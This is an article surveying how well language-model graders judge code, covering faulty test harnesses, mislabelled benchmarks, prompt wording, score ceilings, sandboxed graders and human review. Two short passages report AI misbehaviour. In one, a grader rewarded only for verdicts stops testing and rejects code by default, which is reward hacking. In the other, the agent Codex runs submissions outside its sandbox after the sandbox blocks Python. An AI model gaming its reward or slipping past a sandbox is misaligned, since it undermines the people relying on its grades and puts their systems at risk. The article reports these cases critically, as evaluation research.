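When Python loads this file, it creates the function `check` and does nothing else. The three assertions run only if a later line calls `check(largest)`, and the released files had no such line. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 reference programs and 252 of the 533 buggy ones. The remaining buggy programs failed only because they didn't load, so the test suite amounted to a compile check. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the reference programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

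A working harness should give the reference programs a perfect score, so that result would not have raised suspicion. Running one program with a known wrong answer through the harness would have exposed the fault.

The uncalled assertions affected a filter that Jin and Chen built to overturn unjustified rejections. In Farrag's rerun, the filter wrongly overturned eight rejections of buggy MBPP programs when the assertions weren't called, and none when they were. The uncalled assertions did not affect the graders' measured error rates, because the labels "correct" and "buggy" came from the pairs.

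Tests can also run but check very little. QuixBugs is a set of 40 short algorithms with known bugs, and 35 of the buggy versions passed their released tests. For 34 of the 40 tasks, the hidden part of the test is empty. In HumanEval, the third collection, 12 of 164 buggy programs passed their tests.

Repeated tasks can multiply such errors. The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 tasks, so each reference program appears about six times. Eight of these programs failed stronger tests, and together they appeared 46 times.

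### Defects in programs that pass

Farrag then checked the labels against the strongest public tests for each task and left out programs whose labels those tests contradicted or could not check. The audited set, which also included Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, had 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. Six models judged whether each program met its written requirement.

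Many of the LLM graders' "false" rejections turned out to be right. In 82 cases, a model rejected a Python program labelled correct and proposed a fix that gave a different output on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's output in two. The inputs included very large integers, negative numbers and text with unusual characters.

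Farrag then examined all 135 programs that were labelled correct but that at least one model had rejected when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 had a real defect. Farrag found no defect in 23, and the requirement was too ambiguous to judge another 29. Two programs outside this group also had defects, so 79 of the 424 programs that had passed the audit were wrong on some valid input.

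One of them was the reference solution to an MBPP task that asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 5, the right answer is 5, because 4! is 24 and 5! is 120. The example printed in the task gives 4 instead. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, although 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. A student with a correct solution would fail the printed example, and a grader that correctly rejected the reference program would be marked wrong.

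Other defects came from translating Python into Java. In Python, the condition `n % 2 == 1` correctly identifies −3 as odd because the remainder is 1. In Java the remainder is −1, so the same condition treats −3 as even. A test suite catches this mistake only if it includes a negative odd number.

### Error rates before and after correction

The table compares the original study with Farrag's, using averages that Farrag calculated. The first figure in each cell is for a bare yes-or-no verdict, and the second is for a verdict with an explanation and a proposed fix.

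| Models and labels | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, released labels | 41.9% / 60.7% | 11.5% / 7.9% |
| Farrag's six models, released labels | 14.9% / 20.3% | 6.8% / 5.6% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% / 16.0% | 1.0% / 0.8% |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 3.7% / 5.9% | 1.0% / 0.8% |

The largest drop in false rejections, from 41.9% to 14.9%, occurred with no change in the labels. Jin and Chen tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, while Farrag tested models from late 2026, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Settings and system prompts also changed, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop. The fall from 10.6% to 3.7% comes from correcting the labels, since the verdicts are the same. At the corrected rates, a grader giving bare verdicts on 100 programs, 10 of them wrong, would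 reject about three correct programs and usually catch all 10 wrong ones.

The corrected figure may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so some defective programs that every model accepted probably still count as correct. The figure also depends on how strictly one reads the requirements. For 29 of the 79 defective programs, the only fault occurs at a numeric limit, such as when a result is too large for Java's standard integer type. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

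The false acceptance rate of 1% needs more care, because it covers only programs labelled buggy, nearly all with planted faults. Farrag removed the 79 defective programs from the correct group without adding them to the buggy group. How the graders did on them can be estimated from

observed false rejection rate = (1 − d)r + ds,

where d is the share of programs labelled correct that have a defect, r is the rate at which graders reject the ones without a known defect, and s is the rate at which they reject the defective ones. Here d is 79/424, or 18.6%, r is 3.7%, and the observed rate is 10.6%, which makes s about 41%. The graders therefore accepted roughly 59% of the programs whose defects the tests had missed, compared with 1% of the programs with planted bugs.

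The longer prompt, which asks for an explanation and a fix, raises s to about 60%. Much of the apparent increase in false rejections therefore came from graders finding real defects. But this estimate is biased in favor of the longer prompt, because Farrag looked for defects mostly in programs that models had rejected under it.

Faulty labels can also make a less careful grader look better. With the longer prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 16 (3.8%) of the 424 programs labelled correct, against 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Even if all 16 were defective, Opus failed to reject at least 63 of the 79 defective programs. Haiku may have correctly rejected many more of them.

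Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were alleged logic errors, 14.1% were requirements that the task didn't state, and 13.2% were alleged errors at a boundary, such as the first or last item in a list. Given what Farrag found in the same programs, some of the alleged logic and boundary errors were probably real.

### Working circuits that failed their tests

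Mahmud's main comparison uses 114 pairs of circuits, each with one version that passes a simulation and one that fails it. The models saw one version at a time and had to judge whether it met the specification. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
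| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

All the models except Llama missed at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits. GPT-4.1's low miss rate is not strong evidence that it grades well, because it also rejected most of the correct circuits. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

The benchmark counted 118 false acceptances before an audit of its tests. Six of the original 120 "buggy" circuits had no logic fault and failed only because of how the simulation handled timing. One of them copied its input to its output, but the simulator didn't trigger the copy at the start, so two of 100 comparisons came out wrong. All 12 models judged the circuit correct, and the benchmark counted 12 false acceptances. Three other circuits contained a short artificial delay that made them lag behind the simulated clock. Most models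 had seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one code generator because of those three circuits, and that apparent weakness disappeared when Mahmud removed them.

The two audits corrected errors in opposite directions. Farrag's tests were mostly too weak and passed defective programs, so some of the graders' correct rejections were counted as false. Mahmud's simulations failed six sound circuits, so some correct acceptances were counted as false.

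Mahmud's experiments also suggest why asking for an explanation led to more rejections in Jin and Chen's study. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. Mahmud tested two prompt changes separately on three models that tended to answer briefly. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, while asking for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it made fewer false rejections.

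### High scores for code that fails

Studies often find that graders are generous when they award points instead of verdicts. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) had nine models fill gaps in programs across 1,800 tasks. Hidden tests checked the results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each one out of 10, half for relevance to the surrounding code and half for helpfulness.

| Model | Completions that passed the tests | Average score out of 10 |
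|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

Mistral's code failed about two thirds of the time, but the grader gave it the highest average score of all nine models. That score may still be right, since the grader had to judge whether the code was relevant and helpful, and code with one small bug can be both. Three people scored 450 of the completions, and the grader's score was within two points of their average for 400.

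The grader was too generous in 31 of the 50 larger disagreements and too harsh in 19, a split that could be due to chance. In 19 of the 31 generous cases, the code looked plausible but had a subtle logic error, such as a loop that stopped one step early. In most of the harsh cases, the grader penalized documentation that was short but accurate.

One result probably points to a fault in the study. Mistral's C# completions scored 9.26 on average, almost the same as its Python completions, but their pass rate was 0.0% and their textual similarity to the reference solutions was 0.00. Two C# answers to the same task almost always share some names and keywords, so the text that reached the tests was probably empty or garbled. Either the grader gave unusable answers more than 9 out of 10, or the grader and the tests received different text. Kumarappan and colleagues don't explain the result, and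 the scores alone don't show which of these happened.

Faros AI, a software company, tested its own grader's generosity more directly in *The effort halo*. The grader scores patches from 0 to 1 against a weighted checklist that another model writes for each task, and it doesn't run the code. The company took patches from seven models on 217 programming tasks and kept only those that had passed none of their tests. One model's average score on those patches was still 0.86. That model had solved 16% of the tasks, and its failed patches scored higher than those of a model that had solved 33%.

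A single broken import can make a nearly perfect patch fail every test, and such a patch would still deserve a high score. Faros AI found that these cases made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures, but it checked this on a second benchmark of smaller bug fixes, where it had kept full test logs. The 0.86 came from tasks that asked for new features. Tests for those tasks may call new functions by name, so a patch with one wrong name could fail all of them.

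The audit suggests that the grader rewards certain ways of structuring code. Failed patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote through the agent program Agentless received an average score of 0.68, while those it wrote through another program, SWE-agent, averaged 0.47. Adding comments made almost no difference to the scores, and adding logging and error handling lowered them.

Faros AI sells evaluations that use this grader, so it has an interest in presenting the bias as something it can measure and correct, but it had less reason to invent the bias. It also reports that stronger models generally got higher scores for their failed patches (rank correlation 0.94), so the scores contain information about quality.

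### Verdicts and scores

The answer format may explain part of the contrast between strict verdicts and generous scores. Suppose a grader notices that a function starts from 0 and suspects that it fails on negative numbers. If the grader is asked whether the function meets the requirement, that one suspected fault is enough for a "no". Under the five-part rubric, the same suspicion affects only the 30 points for edge cases, so the function can keep the other 70 and count as correct with a pass mark of 60.

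When the grader suspects a fault but is unsure, the verdict format rejects the code, while the rubric format lowers the score a little and still passes it. The verdict is therefore a false rejection if the suspicion is wrong, and the rubric score leads to a false acceptance if it is right. Raising the pass mark to 90 would make the rubric grader as strict as the verdict grader, so part of its leniency comes from the choice of pass mark.

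Graded scores also hide differences that a grader might otherwise notice. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate programs from 1 to 5, one at a time. The programs came in pairs, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Depending on the model, both programs in a pair got the same score 37 to 60% of the time. QwQ-32B scored the passing program higher in 46% of pairs and the failing one higher in 7%, and the rest were ties.

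Some graders that give verdicts are lenient, so the format isn't the whole explanation. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether people's submissions to beginners' programming contests were correct. On unaltered code in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, GPT-4o accepted 37 to 43% of the wrong programs and rejected 10 to 16% of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter on the same programs, accepting 15 to 27% of the wrong ones and rejecting 33 to 38% of the correct ones.

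GPT-4o had been much stricter in Jin and Chen's study, where it accepted only 4 of 164 buggy HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict. Both the prompts and the bugs differed. Someone had planted the HumanEval bugs in working code, whereas the contest entrants were trying to write correct programs and had probably removed their obvious mistakes before submitting.

A rubric can also make a grader strict. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 504 patches passed a test that reproduced the original bug, and the grader judged 219 of them (43.5%) invalid. Its most common reason was that the patch broke a requirement in the rubric. Many of those rejections may be sound, since a patch can stop one crash and still be a bad fix. But five rejections mentioned compile errors, even though those patches must have compiled to pass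 the test.

None of these studies gave the same programs to the same grader in both formats, so format is a plausible explanation with only indirect support. Anyone who relies on a grader should measure whether it is too lenient or too strict on their own kind of code.

### What a disagreement is evidence of

When a program passes its tests and a grader rejects it, either the grader or the tests may be at fault. In the notation used above, the chance that the program has a defect is

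ds ÷ (ds + (1 − d)r).

With Farrag's values for a bare verdict, s = 41% and r = 3.7%, the answer depends heavily on how many defective programs the tests let through:

| Share of passing programs with a defect (d) | Chance that a rejected one has a defect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 18.6%, as in the audited set | 72% |

When a grader rejects code that passes the tests, the rejection is probably a false alarm if the tests are thorough. If there are only three assertions, as for most MBPP tasks, the grader may well have found a real error. The values of s and r will differ for other graders and other code, but the general pattern will be the same.

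The same reasoning applies when a grader accepts a program that fails its tests. Only 5% of Mahmud's original "buggy" circuits were sound, but counting acceptances of them as errors doubled the graders' error count, because graders accept sound code far more often than faulty code.

A test is more likely to be wrong when several different models disagree with it. In the remaining 114 pairs, there was only one circuit that all 12 models failed, and its specification turned out to conflict with the reference design. Repeated answers from one model add much less evidence. When Mahmud sampled three models five times each, 93 to 94% of the circuits got five identical verdicts, so a model that is wrong once will usually repeat the mistake.

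Running the code on a specific input can often show whether a grader is right. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It gave the example of a call with 35 and 21, which leads to a call with 14 and 21 that repeats forever. Anyone can check this by running the function. They should then compare the result with the written requirement, since the reference solution may have the same defect.

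A proposed fix is weaker evidence than a failing input. Models suggested 121 fixes for programs with no confirmed defect, and 35 of those fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Sometimes the requirement doesn't determine the answer, as with the 29 ambiguous programs. Such cases shouldn't count against the grader or the tests until someone clarifies the requirement.

Disagreements over rubric scores take more work to resolve because the rubric can also be wrong. In one task studied by Gerek and colleagues, the fix was to change a default file permission setting in the web framework Django. Four patches made the same effective change as the reference solution and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. The fourth patch has no defect that the other three lack, so its low score must be a grading error. The reason for the 0.76 is less clear, since the missing points could reflect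 an unnecessary criterion, a shortcoming in the reference solution or another grading error.

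## Where to put the check in a grading system

A teacher or benchmark designer can add a compile check or a test suite to a grading system at several points. They can write the rule into the grader's prompt, add the compiler's output to the prompt, apply the ceiling after the grader has finished, let the grader run the code, or send large disagreements to a person. They can also combine these designs.

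| Design | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule in the prompt | Compile errors that the grader notices | Compile errors that it overlooks | One sentence, but it can make some models useless |
| Show the grader the result | Errors that are hard to spot by reading | Results that the grader misreads or disregards | A working compiler or test suite |
| Apply the ceiling outside the model | Every score above κ for code that doesn't compile | Wrong code that compiles, and undeserved points below κ | A working compiler, and unfair marks when the check is wrong |
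| Let the grader run the code | Wrong answers, including some that the tests miss | Faults for which it finds no failing input | A longer run for each submission, a sandbox and a reference solution |
| Send disagreements to a person | Faulty checks and ceilings as well as faulty grades | Cases where the grader and the check are wrong together | Staff time |

### A sentence in the prompt

The simplest design is to tell the grader that code earns no correctness points unless it compiles. Habibullah and colleagues tested a harsher rule on their 570 computer vision exams. Two people had marked each exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The researchers measured a model's error as the average distance between its total and the mean of the two human totals, and considered a model unusable if its error reached 8 marks.

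The ordinary prompt described the model as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The harsh version replaced this with three sentences. One called the model a harsh teaching assistant, and another told it to give the lowest defensible score to any task that was incomplete, buggy or at odds with the rubric. The last was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With the harsh prompt, 14 of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, left the usable range. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 marks, compared with a human average of about 26. Some of the zeros contradicted the model's own explanation. For example, both human graders gave one student 12 out of 12 for the first question, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0, although the points in its explanation added up to 10.

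The researchers then tested the sentences separately on three models. The table shows the average error in marks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Harsh" sentence only | With the lowest-score sentence | With the no-partial-credit sentence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |

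The word "harsh" had little effect on the grading. The sentence about partial credit alone made Llama and Mistral stop grading, while the sentence about the lowest score affected Qwen more. Calling Mistral "fair" but keeping the other two sentences still left its error at 25.05.

None of the graders could tell for certain whether the code for a task ran. The researchers had removed all output from the students' notebooks, and they didn't run the code, partly because it could take hours on specialized hardware. The sentence therefore made a student's credit depend on a fact that was missing from the prompt. Supplying that fact might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

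Another explanation Habibullah and colleagues considered is that the sentence conflicts with a rubric that awards partial credit. If so, removing the detailed point breakdown from the prompt should have reduced the conflict and the damage. Instead, removing it increased the error for all five models they tried, so the cause is still unknown.

Closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, became less accurate but stayed in the usable range. Their error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 marks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5.

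The harsh prompt made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and seven more accurate on a machine learning exam that 1,038 students took in a different course. Llama 3.1 8B again stopped grading. Most of the models had been marking this exam too generously, so the extra harshness cancelled part of their error. A teacher who tried the prompt only on this exam could easily conclude that it improves a model's grading.

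Fine-tuning largely removed the problem. The researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams, and the harsh prompt then raised the models' error by at most 0.32 marks. But few courses have thousands of answers that two people have marked.

These results are a strong reason not to forbid partial credit in a prompt. They are weaker evidence against setting a maximum score, since "code that does not compile can earn at most 40 points" still allows partial credit, and the researchers didn't test a sentence like that. Nearly all the open models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a grader that follows the rule perfectly can apply it only when it detects a compile error.

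### The result in the grader's prompt

A grader that is given the compiler's message or the test results doesn't have to guess whether the code compiles or passes its tests. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM4VV (2024), a project in which language models write tests for compilers, used evidence from compiling and running the code.

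The measured benefit ranges from almost nothing to perfect accuracy, depending on what the results reveal. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag ran each program on the examples printed in its task. For each example, the prompt gave six models the returned value, the expected value, and whether the two matched. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points, from about 16%, and false acceptances fell by 0.5 points.

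Even that small drop in false rejections is uncertain. After Farrag corrected the labels of programs with real defects, the drop was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The compile and test results changed verdicts in both directions. On programs labelled correct, 96 rejections became acceptances, but 57 acceptances became rejections. On buggy programs, 22 acceptances became rejections and 5 rejections became acceptances. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected slightly more of the correct programs when it had the results.

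The effect is probably small partly because the examples in a task description tend to be easy. If the description of the largest-number task gives only (3, 9, 4), the function that starts from 0 returns the expected 9. The grader then receives a matching result, which doesn't show whether the function works on lists of negative numbers.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found a much larger effect with stronger evidence. They asked six models to judge patches that GPT-5.4 had written for open-source Python projects. In one condition, the graders received an organized summary of the changes and of possible omissions, which nobody had checked by running anything. In the other, they received the results of the projects' official tests. The main comparison used 122 patches, of which 90 were defective. These are the results for four of the models:

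| Grader | Defective patches rejected: summary → test results | Correct patches rejected: summary → test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

Five of the six models improved on both measures, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B judged every patch correctly. But the same official tests had determined which patches were correct, so the graders only had to repeat the test results. Guo and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper limit.

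Some models misread even the test results they were given. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 49 when it had the test results. In the wrong rejections that the researchers examined, the explanation stated that the tests had failed, although the prompt showed that they had passed. The researchers recommend that software act directly on a clear test result so that a small model doesn't have to interpret it.

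Farrag also cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which telling two LLM judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their judgments. A grader may have good reason to reject code that passes weak tests, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But a system designer can't assume a grader will defer to a result just because the prompt includes it.

Official tests don't exist for most new code, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing. Of the patches that still failed such a test, 82% were defective, compared with about 74% of all patches in the comparison. Of those that passed, 30% were correct, compared with about 26% overall. If the patches with usable tests were typical, failing was modest evidence that a patch was defective, and passing was almost no evidence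 that it was correct.

A compiler's message is closer to an official test result than to a printed example, because it establishes whether the code as submitted can run in that environment. It should help with errors the grader would otherwise miss. It won't make the grader deduct points for a missing semicolon, so the prompt also has to state how many points to deduct for a failed compile. Neither Farrag nor Guo and colleagues tested compiler messages together with a stated deduction in grading that allows partial credit.

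### A ceiling outside the model

If a failed compile always triggers the same score ceiling κ, ordinary software can apply it instead of the grader. The grader returns its raw score f, and the software then compiles the code and replaces f with min(f, κ) if the compile fails. This corrects every ceiling violation, whether the grader missed the error, gave it too little weight or misread the compiler's message.

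Vrdoljak and colleagues apply the ceilings in ExpertCrowd-SWE this way. They do the same with the pass-or-fail conditions, which can set a score to zero in 14 of the 100 tasks. These rules rarely correct a language model's judgment, but they are a practical example of an external ceiling.

Using a cap instead of an all-or-nothing rule preserved a good deal of information. Four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts. With partial credit, those models averaged 32% to 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

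Vrdoljak and colleagues also calculated what each attempt would have scored without the rules. The ceiling lowered 12.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's scores but only 4.8% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. The strongest models lost more in total, which the benchmark's designers attribute to their higher scores before the rules applied.

A zero is hard to interpret without the score the attempt had before the pass-or-fail conditions applied. These conditions gave zero to 11 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and 10 by Qwen 3.8 Max. Claude's attempts lost an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they had met a substantial share of the criteria, while Qwen's lost 0.00 because they had met almost none.

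An external rule has to be hard to trick, because no grader looks at the result afterwards. For 30 of the tasks, the designers supplied dishonest solutions, such as ones that edit the tests or recognize the inputs used for grading, and confirmed that the grading software rejects them. Course staff could try a few such submissions on their own server before the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues built a stricter evaluator for programs that use PETSc, a library for large scientific calculations. If a program fails to compile, crashes, uses memory unsafely or breaks the library's basic rules, it gets zero and the evaluation stops. Otherwise, the evaluator measures the program's accuracy and speed, and then language models assess qualities such as readability and the choice of algorithm.

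Zhang and colleagues gave three models six problems, with three attempts at each. Of the 54 attempts, 25 got zero, all because they failed to compile or crashed. Stopping early saved the cost of grading those programs with a language model, but it also left them without raw scores. Claude Opus 4.6's code crashed on all three attempts at an easy problem. The researchers describe that code as otherwise high-quality, but its zeros can't be told apart from zeros for a hopeless attempt.

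Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also differed in ways their overall averages don't show. Both averaged about 39 out of 100, but Claude passed the initial checks on 12 of 18 attempts and averaged about 58 on those, while Gemini passed on 9 and averaged about 78. Part of the gap between 58 and 78 comes from a hard problem on which Claude passed the checks three times, with middling scores, and Gemini never passed them.

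Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model that judged quality, and the scores of 12 programs changed by only 1.1 points on average. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but all 12 programs had passed the initial checks. Comparing judges on code that doesn't compile, where a ceiling matters, would require running them on the programs that the evaluator rejects.

An external ceiling does nothing about wrong code that compiles, and it caps sound code whenever the compile check is wrong.

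### A grader that runs the code

A grader with access to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, can look for failures that the existing tests miss. Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter to find such counterexamples for contest problems. Arbiter receives the problem statement and a program, and it can write and run its own tests. It then submits a verdict, an explanation and, if the verdict is a failure other than a compile error, a short script that prints an input on which the program should fail.

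A separate system checks the input. Suppose Arbiter submits (−5, −2, −8) for the function that finds the largest number. The system first confirms that this is a non-empty list of integers, as the problem requires. It then runs a reference solution, which returns −2, and the student's function, which returns 0. The student's function has failed on a valid input, so the rejection of the student's code no longer depends on Arbiter's judgment. An empty list might crash the function, but the system would reject that input because the problem doesn't allow it.

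Running code helped, and training helped more. The table compares three versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Accuracy is measured on 900 C++ programs from a 2026 contest series, two thirds of them wrong. The last column also includes faulty programs from another contest site.

| Version | Verdicts that were right | Wrong programs for which it found a failing input |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | About 65% | 16.1% |
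| With a sandbox | 71.4% | 40.6% |
| With a sandbox and training (Arbiter) | 87.4% | 62.7% |

The version that only read the code was no better than rejecting every program, which would have been right about 67% of the time. But a stronger model can do well without a sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8 found failing inputs for 75.7% of the wrong programs just by reading them.

The hardest cases for any test-based system are programs that pass the tests and are still wrong. Deng and colleagues used 1,046 such programs, each of which had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that made it fail. Arbiter found a failing input for 50.7% of them. The untrained model rejected 87.6% of these programs when it only read them, but 67.4% when it had a sandbox. It probably ran a few tests, found nothing wrong and accepted the code. A grader can easily mistake a failure to find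 bugs for proof that the code is correct.

Deng and colleagues also found that a grader might not use its tools. When they rewarded the model only for the right verdict, its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting code without testing it. They changed the reward so that three quarters of the credit for rejecting a wrong program depended on finding an input confirmed to make it fail.

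Farrag observed a different problem in a small experiment with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent reviewed 300 short Python programs and had permission to run code. It used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the submission with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the original program just once. Running the correction can show that it works, but not that the original was wrong. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

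Codex also ran some code outside its sandbox. When the sandbox blocked Python, the agent's automatic approval setting let it continue unsandboxed. That is a serious risk when the submissions come from students or other models, because a submission could delete files or read the answer key.

A confirmed failing input doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations. For programs that compiled, the failing input worked in 71.6% of cases where the explanation was correct and in 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty. A student can therefore trust a confirmed input but should be a little careful with the explanation.

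Machine confirmation requires a reference solution and a program that recognizes valid inputs. Deng and colleagues hired experienced competitive programmers to write the input checks for 39 problems. Six of the problems allow more than one right answer, so the programmers also had to write custom output checks for those. A course that reuses its assignments could justify the work more easily than one that sets new problems every year. Teachers would also have to decide how many marks to deduct for a failing input, since one failure doesn't show how much of the program is wrong.

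*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites earlier work in which graders that run code and graders that only read it worked best together.

### Disagreements for a person, and why to keep the raw score

The remaining design compares the grader's score with the result of compiling and testing the code, and sends large disagreements to a person. This requires the system to store the raw score.

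If the system applies a ceiling of κ to submissions that fail to compile, the violation rate calculated from the final marks is always zero, however often the grader's original marks exceeded κ. The final marks look consistent, but the same grader may be giving undeserved points to wrong programs that compile, which the ceiling doesn't cover.

Suppose five students submit functions that find the largest number in a list. The rubric again reserves 60 of its 100 points for code that runs, so κ is 40. The system sends a submission to a person if it doesn't compile but has a raw score at least 15 points above κ, or if it compiles but fails a test and still has full correctness points.

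| Submission | Compiles? | Tests passed | Raw score | Mark with the ceiling | Goes to a person? | Mark after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: right method | Yes | 4 of 4 | 95 | 95 | No | 95 |
| Ben: right method, missing semicolon | No | None | 92 | 40 | Yes | 32 |
| Chloe: a heading and an unfinished loop | No | None | 25 | 25 | No | 25 |
| Dev: starts from 0 | Yes | 3 of 4 | 90 | 90 | Yes | 60 |
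| Ella: right method, uses a library the server lacks | No | None | 88 | 40 | Yes | 88 |

The ceiling alone changes two marks. It reduces Ben's from 92 to 40, much closer to the 32 points he earned for format, time and memory. But it takes 48 points from Ella, whose code is fine and whose assignment allowed the library. Dev's code compiles, so he keeps his 90 even though it gives the wrong answer for negative numbers.

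A reviewer can correct all three. The compiler reports a missing file for Ella's program, so the reviewer installs the library, confirms that the program passes the tests and restores the raw score of 88. Installing the library also helps every other student who used it. Dev's failed test shows that the 30 points for edge cases have no basis, so the reviewer removes them, which leaves 60. The reviewer also removes all of Ben's correctness points.

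The raw scores also show how the grader behaved. Two of the three submissions that failed to compile scored above κ. After the reviewer fixes the server, only Ben's and Chloe's still fail, and one of those two is a violation. Someone who saw only the capped marks would find no violations and two students with exactly 40, and couldn't tell that one mark had involved a grader error and the other a server fault.

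Raw scores also let the department recalculate every mark if it later decides that κ should have been 60. It can't do that from a column of 40s, and grading the submissions again is a poor substitute because an LLM grader may give a different score the second time. The points for each criterion, the grader's explanation, the compiler's message and the compiler version belong in the same record as the raw score.

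Systems that stop when a program fails to compile, as the PETSc evaluator does, have no raw LLM score to keep. Grading even a random sample of the failed programs would give an estimate of how often the LLM scores them above the ceiling. Most courses can afford this, and the scores don't have to affect anyone's mark.

The review itself takes more time. Suppose that out of 1,000 submissions, 20 fail to compile but score far above κ, and another 60 compile and fail a test but still get full correctness points. A person would have to review 80 programs, which would take more than 13 hours at ten minutes each. A higher threshold would reduce this work but let more mistakes through.

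If a person reviews only the submissions on which the grader and the tests disagree, errors that both miss will go unnoticed. For example, if the tests had no list of negative numbers, Dev's function would pass all of them, the grader would still give it 90, and nobody would look at it. Reviewing a small random sample of the submissions on which the grader and the tests agree would help find such cases.

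What the reviewer knows beforehand also matters. Someone who has just read that the grader gave 92 may judge the code more generously. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses a language model to settle disputed grades of patches, and avoids this problem by withholding the test outcome and the other graders' verdicts from it. The model receives the task, the patch, a reference solution and the tests, and can also report that the tests demand details a correct patch doesn't need. A human reviewer could likewise mark the code before looking at the compiler's message and the raw score.

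People can also refine the rubric before grading begins. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, an expert does this once for each bug, and a language model then applies the rubric to every patch for that bug. Human raters judged 94% of the patches the model rejected to be invalid. Among patches on which the raters all agreed, 80% of those the model accepted were valid. A reviewer with limited time would therefore find more mistakes by checking the patches that such a grader accepts.

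The human raters were unanimous on 70.4% of the 115 patches. The model's agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 on those patches and 0.57 across all of them. Human markers also differed on the computer vision exam, where the average difference between two people marking the same student ranged from 0.85 marks for the most consistent pair to 3.55 for the least consistent. A second reviewer may be worth the extra time when a disputed submission carries many marks.
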